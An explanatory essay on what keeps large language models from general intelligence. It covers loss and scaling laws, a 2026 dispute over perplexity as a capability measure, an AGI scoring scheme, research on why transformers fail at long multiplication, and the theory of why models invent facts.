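# What keeps large language models from general intelligence, and how well this is understood

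## The claim, and what it would take to know a model's limits

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks, and the resulting models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most proposed definitions require the ability to do, or learn to do, roughly the whole range of cognitive tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs will reach AGI, and about what would stop them if they don't.

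One position in that dispute is that nobody knows what would keep large language models from general intelligence. Steve Newman, a software engineer, wrote in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (Second Thoughts, August 2025): "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why."

Newman's candidates for what models lacked were memory, continuous learning, and perhaps judgement and insight, but he thought all of them debatable. ChatGPT already had a form of memory, so it was wrong to say simply that it had none. "Judgement" and "insight" seemed to him crude labels that would each turn out to cover many different things, and he could not tell whether a model that acquired judgement in mathematics would have any in messier work. He was sure only that AI still could not do a lot of things, and he found it harder and harder to say which. His most recent example was GPT-5, which OpenAI had just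 released with a mechanism that automatically set how long the model thought about a question. By many reports, it often got this wrong. A system that could solve doctoral-level science problems could not reliably tell which questions needed thought, and none of the usual names for a missing ability describes that failure very well.

Newman also distrusted lists of missing abilities. In the 1980s and 1990s he attended a computer graphics conference where each year's films looked real to him until he saw the next year's, with better light or better hair, and noticed what the old ones had lacked. He suspects that AI works the same way, with each model's gaps becoming visible once a better model has filled them. He wonders whether reaching AGI will involve any moment of insight, or only a long grind after which nobody can pick out the key idea. That possibility matters for the claim because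 people tend to conflate reaching AGI with finding out what was missing, and researchers might do the first without ever doing the second.

Others deny that there is any such gap in knowledge, either because they think they know the obstacle or because they think there is none. *Continual Learning* identifies the obstacle in its subtitle as the lack of an ability to learn continually, and other critics have longer lists of missing abilities that include hierarchical planning, learning from video and reliability. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks there is no obstacle. He told the journalist Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company had settled the debate about how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI." His company sells these models, so his confidence is weak evidence by itself, though he also sees unreleased models that most of his critics don't.

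### How a language model is made

The question is hard partly because engineers do not write a model's abilities into it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, simplifies the process to three steps. Engineers build a large computer, use it to train a predictor on a very large body of data, then apply other techniques to draw out what the predictor can already do.

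The first stage, pretraining, starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, to slightly raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns some grammar and chemistry without being explicitly taught either, because both help it predict the next token.

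A model's weights stop changing when training ends. Anything it takes in afterwards stays in its context window, the text it can consider at one time, and is lost once it leaves the window. Within the window, a model can learn a task from a few examples without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Pachocki credits GPT-3 with it. There is a separate dispute over whether in-context learning can replace continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill while in use.

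A model produces its answer one token at a time, and the limited computation it does for each token may be too little for a hard question. If the model first writes out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, each step enters the context window and later steps can build on it. GPT-4 could do this productively, according to Pachocki, and OpenAI then set out to train for it.

That training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the sequences that scored well more probable. This is easiest on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests or proving a theorem formally. A model that has learned to use long chains of thought this way is called a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early examples.

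When a finished model fails at a task, there are several possible causes. The network's design might make the task impossible. The training data might have contained no examples of it. The network might have the ability, but reinforcement learning, which concentrated on code and mathematics, never brought it out. The context window might be too small, or the prompt might be bad. All of these can produce the same wrong answer, so someone who sees only the answer can't tell which one caused it.

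### What the training measure leaves open

Pretraining has a precise measure of success, the loss, but it does not reveal what a model can and cannot do. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a text it did not train on. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

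Loss falls in a regular way as models grow, and researchers describe the fall with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the results of many training runs. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights in the network and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because no reader could predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. A, B, a and b are constants determined by the fitting. The exponents a and b are well below 1, so returns diminish. If a is 0.3, ten times as many weights cut the second term in half, and another tenfold increase is needed to halve it again.

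A laboratory can use such a formula to decide how large a network to train and on how much data, but the formula has no term for any particular ability. L is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any one skill. Suppose that one token in ten thousand depends on some ability, and that a new model gives the right token there a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 1%. The new model has an ability that the old one, for practical purposes, lacked, yet the average loss has fallen by only ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045, which nobody would notice. Loss can also drop visibly without any new ability, when many small gains in guessing common phrases add up. The formula's only inputs are N and D, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, chains of thought and tools, which all come later.

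At the end of 2026, two of the leading companies argued over how much this matters. In November, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code, and proposed the measure as a shared standard for all developers. He wanted them to agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Brockman called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

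There is a good but limited case for that description. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI's move to a model with a loss of about 0.76 brought groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems that the company had been giving its models for more than a year. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the model that produced the mathematics results.

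Yet Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted those abilities from the curve. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but writes that he does not know what they will be, or whether OpenAI is testing for them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted where on the axis each ability would appear.

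Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. His strongest evidence was OpenAI's own data, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for general capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137, below the reasoning models o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. *The Case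 Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Faisal quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do "but not an upper bound". Kaplan was arguing about regulation, but his point applies directly to Newman's puzzle, because knowing a model's limits means knowing an upper bound. A low loss is evidence that a network has a lot of capability to draw out, but a mediocre loss doesn't rule out that someone will find a way to get far more from the network next year, which is roughly what happened between GPT-4o and o3.

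Pachocki had conceded much of this before Kaplan wrote. One weakness he lists in his measure is that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability without changing perplexity. Another is that OpenAI doesn't know the floor, the E in the formula, for its own test data, so it can't say how much improvement is left. He expects small reductions in loss near the floor to go with larger leaps in intelligence, which may be right but would make the curve even harder to interpret.

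People still dispute how much of the recent progress comes from better prediction. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that time came after pretraining (GPT-4.5, a larger network, is the exception). The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. Loss falls steeply again from GPT-5.3 onwards, and the mathematical results come from this later period. That fits Pachocki's view that a better predictor has more capability to draw out, but doesn't establish it, since other parts of the training were improving at the same time.

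### What counts as missing

Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would leave open which abilities general intelligence requires. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to specify them in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make that measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. They take ten broad abilities from the theory and adapt human tests for each. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

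| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for long-term memory storage stand out. The tests measure whether a system can remember the gist of a story, or learn a user's correction and keep applying it unprompted. Under this definition, GPT-5 was not AGI because it fell 43 points short, ten of them for storing new memories, which at least begins to answer Newman's question.

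The map of human abilities has a century of testing behind it, but the step from there to a score for a machine has much less. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that whoever applies the definition still decides how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and combine them. These choices can change the score greatly. If only the first four rows of the table count, which is close to what many people have in mind when they call someone intelligent, GPT-5 gets 36 points out of 40, or 90%. If all ten scores count but the ordinary average is replaced with a geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, GPT-5 gets zero because one of the ten is zero. There is a case for the geometric mean, since an ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no lasting memory, which it would not do in many jobs. *Continual Learning* mentions a published criticism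 of the ordinary average on similar grounds, that it neglects how the abilities depend on one another.

The same essay makes the more basic point that the underlying theory describes how test scores vary together but does not explain why. A zero in the table therefore shows where a model has a deficit, but not what causes it. The theory's grouping of abilities also comes from people, and an LLM's abilities need not group the same way. Two abilities that belong under one heading in people might have separate causes in an LLM, or a single cause might lower the scores in several rows.

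A 2026 essay in *Nature* argued that current models already qualify as generally intelligent. If that is the right use of the term, the first half of Newman's statement is false and the second half has nothing to explain. But a system that can't retain what it learned last week has the same limitation whether we call it a general intelligence with a bad memory or say that its bad memory keeps it from being one.

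Other definitions of AGI change what counts as missing. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so their score does not directly predict which jobs a model could take over. If AGI means a system that can do most paid work, the list of what models lack will be different and probably longer. Newman noticed that Altman tied AGI to continuous learning at the launch of GPT-5, a gap Newman had never heard him mention before.

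### Three questions for each case

Particular failures are easier to argue about than the word. A model either can or cannot do a given thing under given conditions, and the answer doesn't wait on a definition. For any failure that someone offers as evidence of a limit, there are three things to find out:

1. Is the failure real? Other people should be able to reproduce it, and it should belong to the model. A test can produce failures of its own, through an ambiguous instruction, a cap on the length of the answer or a puzzle that has no solution.
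2. Does anyone know the cause? A name is not enough here. "It lacks insight" restates the failure. A diagnosis should let a researcher predict where else the failure will turn up and what would remove it, and the best evidence for one is an experiment in which somebody changes the supposed cause and the failure goes away.
3. Would that cause persist under more scale, different training or tools? Only if it would is the failure an obstacle, in the sense of something that keeps the present kind of model short of general intelligence whatever its developers do.

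Whether researchers understand a failure and whether it can be removed are largely separate questions. Researchers may fully understand a failure and find that a small change in training removes it, or understand it just as well and be unable to remove it. A failure may also disappear from one model to the next without anyone learning what caused it, as Newman's graphics films would suggest.

The third question is the hardest because it is about models that nobody has built. A mathematical proof that a certain kind of network cannot do something would answer it only for that kind of network, and developers can often add a chain of thought or a tool that the proof left out. Most answers rest on extrapolation instead, and the fourth row of the table shows how that can go wrong. GPT-4 scored zero out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to handle new problems without relying on learned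 routines, and two years later GPT-5 scored seven. In 2023, one could reasonably have taken GPT-4's zero for a limit inherent to next-token prediction. If thezvi's reading of the loss figures is right, the underlying network hardly became a better predictor between the two models.

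## Long multiplication: a failure that took years to explain

Long multiplication once looked like good evidence for that kind of limit. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers. GPT-4 got 59% right and ChatGPT got 55%, and accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer. A child who has learned the method can multiply any of these numbers with pencil and paper.

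The models also failed at two other tasks as the problems grew. One was a logic puzzle in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The other was to pick numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are next to each other in the list. This is a dynamic programming problem, meaning it can be solved by building up from smaller versions of itself. All three tasks have a known procedure with small steps, so the researchers could draw each solution as a graph of intermediate results and compare it with what a model wrote.

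More training didn't fix the problem. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering every size up to three digits by three and four digits by two. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it on problems with the working written out gave the same pattern. They then spent $50,000 continuing the answers-only training long after the scores had levelled off, because small networks sometimes learn a general method late, but GPT-3 did not learn one.

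They concluded that the models were matching fragments of computations they had seen before. The sub-calculations needed for a test problem had appeared much more often in the training data when the model got the problem right than when it got it wrong. When the model trained on written working was given four-digit by two-digit problems, a size new to it, 82% of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working, so the working can't have produced them. They also argued mathematically that small errors compound over many steps, and suggested that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, might be inherently limited on such tasks.

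The matching account plausibly describes what these models did, but it doesn't explain why they failed to learn a simple procedure from 1.8 million examples.

### One product by hand

Multiplying 4738 by 6259 shows what a network has to do to get a single digit right. The usual method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, adds the products that belong in the same column, and carries.

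| Column, from the right | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8×9 | 72 | 0 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 8×5, 3×9 | 67 | 7 | 74 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 8×2, 3×5, 7×9 | 94 | 7 | 101 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 8×6, 3×2, 7×5, 4×9 | 125 | 10 | 135 | 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 3×6, 7×2, 4×5 | 52 | 13 | 65 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 7×6, 4×2 | 50 | 6 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 4×6 | 24 | 5 | 29 | 9 | 2 |
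| 8 | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The answer is 29,655,142. In symbols, number the digits of the two factors from the right as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. The total for column k is then

tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column before. The digit to write is the remainder when tₖ is divided by 10, and the new carry is the whole number of tens in tₖ.

The digit in the fourth column, a 5, depends on four products directly and on six more through the carry, so mistakes far away can change it. Leaving out the 7 carried into column three, for example, would lower that column's total from 101 to 94 and its carry from 10 to 9, which would change the digit in column four from 5 to 4.

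The first and last digits are much easier to get. The last depends only on 8×9, and the first follows from a rough estimate, 4.7 × 6.3, or a little under 30. Dziri and colleagues found that models learned these shortcuts and got the first and last digits right far more often than the whole answer. The task is also harder for a chatbot because it writes the answer from left to right, while the carries run from right to left.

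### A theorem that seems to explain the failure

A transformer has a mathematical limit on what it can do in one pass. It consists of a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on information from earlier ones. A model that has to answer immediately therefore gets the same number of sequential steps for two-digit numbers as for two-hundred-digit ones.

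Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this into a theorem. They proved that a transformer can solve only problems in the complexity class TC0 if the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A problem is in TC0 if circuits can solve it with a depth that stays the same for inputs of any length and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. The gates can do ordinary logic and can also check whether at least k of their inputs are true.

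Most theorists believe TC0 is a small class. If they are right, no transformer that answers immediately can solve every system of linear equations, for example. The limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still succeed on short ones. It also assumes that the network does not read its own output, but a model writing a chain of thought does.

In their later paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that the gain from writing out steps depends on how many steps the model writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a simple device that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a small memory. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly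 the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs use the written tokens as a machine's memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that T written steps are enough to compute anything a circuit with T gates can. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a chain of unlimited length can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer.

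Multiplying two whole numbers is in TC0, and *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) lists it among the standard examples, even though the task seems to fit the argument above: it has many steps, the fixed-depth network fails at it, and writing out the working helps. A circuit can form all the digit products at once. A person works out the carries one after another, but a circuit with counting gates can compute them all in a fixed number of layers.

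Multiplication being in TC0 doesn't by itself show that a transformer can do it, since the theorem only sets an upper limit on what transformers can compute. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length, as long as its width grows with the square of the number of digits. So the TC0 limit can't be why GPT-4 failed. Dziri and colleagues themselves noted that transformers could in principle express all three of their tasks.

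This mistake is easy to make with other failures too. A theorem about what a network can represent covers every possible setting of its weights, but training has to find one good setting through a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the error a little. Even if some setting multiplies perfectly, there may be no such series that leads to it.

### Why training missed the middle digits

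Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied the training itself. They trained very small transformers, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. They wrote all numbers with the last digit first, so that each carry went to the next digit written. A network trained only on questions and answers got about 1% of the products right, but about 81% of the individual digits. A network with twelve layers did no better.

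They then trained the same two-layer design with a method called implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first included the written working. Each pass through the data removed a few more tokens of it, until only the question and the answer were left. The finished network answered immediately, as the failing one did, but got 100% of the products right. The two networks differed only in how they were trained, so the design can't have caused the first one's failure.

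The researchers compared the successful network with the failing one by changing one input digit at a time and measuring how much each output digit's score moved. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer responded to the input digits that they depend on. In the failing one, many of these responses were missing. The researchers also used a simple linear formula to estimate the column total (the 101 or the 135 in the table above) from the activity inside each network, which worked much better in the successful network.

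They could also see roughly how the successful network multiplies. In the first layer, each attention head picks out a pair of digits, and the network stores information about their product at that position in the text. When the network produces a digit of the answer, the second layer reads the required products from the positions where they are stored. For column three of the example, these would be 8×2, 3×5 and 7×9, along with the earlier products that determine the carry.

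The failing network never built this system of storage and retrieval. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never the four in between. Those four digits were then the only source of error left for training to reduce, yet the error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues interpret this as a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, even though a far better setting exists.

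To test the explanation, they added a second training signal. Two attention heads in the second layer now had to predict the column total at each step, and the quantity that training reduced became

L = L_text + λ · L_total

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_total is the average squared error in the predicted totals, and λ sets how much the second part counts. The two-layer network then got 99% of products right, with no written working at any stage. That is the kind of evidence a diagnosis needs.

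The repair works only for multiplication, and it gives the network the intermediate results that it had failed to discover. Bai and colleagues used only four-digit numbers and networks vastly smaller than GPT-4, so applying their explanation to commercial models is an inference, though one supported by GPT-4 also doing best on the end digits. Their claim that scale doesn't help is also stronger than their evidence. They cite a model with two billion weights that other researchers trained to 95%, and they treat that result as a plateau, but it is far higher than 1%.

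Wei (2026) thinks the diagnosis is more fundamentally wrong. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* argues that multiplication doesn't require long-range connections, and that they appear only because people write the numbers in a line and give them to a network with a fixed number of steps. Wei arranged the products of binary digits on a two-dimensional grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and trained a network with 321 weights on numbers of up to six binary digits. By repeating its one step as often as necessary, the network multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without a mistake in any test. Transformers on the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it.

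Wei's result is striking, but it changes less than Wei suggests. The grid starts with all the digit products already calculated and in position. Calculating and placing them was much of what Bai's network had to learn. An LLM also reads its text in a line, so it does need the long-range connections, as Wei accepts. Wei does establish that the difficulty depends on the combination of task, format and network, which is another reason not to treat failure at multiplication as a measure of how well a system reasons.

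### What removed the failure in practice

Developers had mostly found a way around the problem, by letting models write out the working, before anyone explained it. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a reason why this helps. A model that answers directly needs memory that grows with the square of the number of digits, while a model that writes its steps needs only single-digit products, shifts and additions, which it can reuse for numbers of any length. In the experiments of *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), models trained on written steps got at least 99.8% of products right at every length from eight digits to sixteen. GPT-3's failure with written working is consistent with this, because it occurred on problems larger than those it was trained on.

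Reinforcement learning then made models use the steps they already knew how to write. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows this with training data in which only a minority of the multiplication examples, such as 10% or 25%, included the steps. After ordinary training, the model's most probable response was nearly always wrong. In some runs, randomly sampled responses were right about as often as the data had included steps, presumably because the model sometimes wrote the steps and then got the answer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy from about zero to 100%. Someone who tested the model before reinforcement learning would have concluded that it couldn't multiply.

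Commercial models improved in a similar way. Yuntian Deng, one of the developers of implicit chain of thought, told AIhub that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while the reasoning model o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. In May 2025, no model solved the nine-digit problem in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right. The June update also corrected the nine-digit problem's expected answer, which the software had rounded in the first run, so this error may partly explain the 2025 failure.

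Models still make errors in long multiplication when they write out little reasoning. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested multiplication with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Models that reasoned little or not at all did very poorly, and none scored above 60% on a measure of, roughly, how many of an answer's significant digits are correct before the first error. Scores improved only when models could reason at length. On the harder kinds of calculation, models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per problem. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but couldn't verify that the commercial ones didn't, so those models' scores are best read as upper bounds.

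Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, found a similar trade-off among newer models. They measured a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits, so two four-digit numbers with no zeros score 64. GPT-5.4 dropped to 50% accuracy at about 69. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to 100, and its accuracy began to fall only at around 360, roughly the level of two ten-digit numbers. But it used at least ten times as many tokens as the other models, and took over an hour on sets of problems that the others finished in minutes.

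Models can multiply more reliably, and with less computation, by running code. OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes reasoning models with full access to ChatGPT's tools, and a model that can run Python doesn't need to do the multiplication itself. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without code on a simpler task, adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. Every model without code, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, got worse as the numbers grew. Most of their mistakes came from lining up the numbers wrongly or mishandling a borderline carry. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code made very few errors, all when it didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

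### Whether a calculator settles the matter

Difficulty with long multiplication doesn't in itself seem to be an obstacle to general intelligence. Few people can multiply four-digit numbers in their heads, and we don't think less of engineers for using calculators. An obstacle to general intelligence would have to remain whatever tools a model had, and a calculator makes up for poor mental arithmetic.

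Kreitner and colleagues disagree, and call tools and long reasoning chains "merely crutches". They argue that a model that uses thousands of tokens on one product can't compute many products in a long engineering problem, and that a model that hands every calculation to a tool can't use the numbers in its own internal processing. They instead encode each number as a single token that contains its binary digits, which let even small models learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly. This suggests that the deficit results from how developers feed numbers to models, and that developers could fix it if they had enough reason to.

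Bie and colleagues accept that tools or special training could probably fix arithmetic. They worry instead that correcting weaknesses one at a time, as people discover them, won't lead to reliable general systems, because nobody can fully anticipate the next weakness.

Bai's diagnosis gives some support to that worry. Every successful repair depended on people who already knew the intermediate steps and supplied them as written working, column totals, or the program inside the calculator. The small network failed to learn the task from answers alone, even though it had the capacity to do it. Models could fail in the same way wherever an answer depends on many scattered details and nobody has written down how to combine them, as when a lawyer judges how a change to one clause affects the rest of a long contract. There is no equivalent of a calculator for that judgment, and an error in it would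 be harder to spot than a wrong digit.

How often this happens in large models is unknown. Reinforcement learning can strengthen useful intermediate steps that a model produces only occasionally, as long as some of its attempts succeed and the results can be checked. If the diagnosis also applies to large models, the weakness should therefore persist mainly in tasks where success is rare at first or hard to verify. Bai and colleagues didn't test this prediction. They expect that a more general training signal could teach networks to make long-range connections, but they leave finding one to future work.

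## Invented facts: a failure with a known cause that persists

Researchers can explain why language models invent facts at least as well as they can explain why the models struggle with long multiplication, but developers have not stopped the models from inventing facts. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

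Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement that a model makes with confidence. The word covers errors with different causes. If Kalai's birthday never appeared in the training data, the model could only guess. But in ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, even though the question contained all the information it needed. Models also misstate facts that appeared many times in their training data.

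### Why a good predictor makes things up

Bad training data is part of the cause, but Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if every sentence in the data were true. Their proof compares writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true.

Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. A judge has to sort a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training source and half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is then

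err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_judge is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the total probability that the training source gives to the same statements.

Suppose the statements are the 365 possible birthdays of a woman named Ana, and the model has no information about her. It gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge is wrong on the valid half of the test, so err_judge is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

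A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the source usually does give a date, so the model's δ is large. But pretraining tends to push δ towards zero, because if a model gives the accepted statements too much or too little probability in total, rescaling their probabilities lowers the loss. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense, like a forecaster whose average predicted chance of rain matches how often it rains. OpenAI found GPT-4 well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning.

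Nothing in the proof depends on transformers, or on writing one word at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so each one has to appear in the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing using a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

A newspaper archive might contain ten birthday notices: four for the mayor, three for the doctor, and one each for three other residents. The singleton rate is 30%, because three of the ten notices are about people who appear only once. By Turing's estimate, the next notice has a 30% chance of being about somebody who isn't in the archive yet. People who appear once only just made it into the archive, and their number indicates how many similar people just missed it. If someone then asks a calibrated model about each resident as often as the newspaper writes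 about them, about 30% of the questions will concern people the model has never seen. It will usually give a date for them, as the newspaper does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

The one-off facts matter because they show how much is missing, not because models get them wrong. A model may remember all three of those residents perfectly.

Ten notices are far too few for the theorem, because it subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million notices and the same share of one-offs, the theorem implies that, with 99% probability, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 28% wrong.

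This diagnosis correctly predicts where some errors will appear. Models rarely invent the capital of a country, which their training data repeats many times. The diagnosis does worse with references to books and articles. Publications usually get many mentions, so the singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That may be true, but a poor model could be blamed for almost any error that the theorem doesn't predict.

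The same explanation has better support for letter counting. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and counted correctly, much as writing out the steps had fixed multiplication.

### Why later training leaves the habit in place

The theorem covers models straight after pretraining. Developers then train them further, and could in principle teach them to say "I don't know" whenever they would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues think this works only in part, because developers care about tests that reward guessing.

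Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can then expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from declining. Even a random birthday, with one chance in 365, is worth trying. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · L

With a penalty of 3, a guess at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline to answer. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. The break-even confidence for a penalty of L is L/(1 + L), which is 75% here. Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state such a penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it.

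Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only a little. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, shows how this can distort a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with one point off for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

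The 2026 paper tested whether ordinary scoring discourages a fix that works. In this fix, a model answers twice, is asked whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. They also imply that it cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

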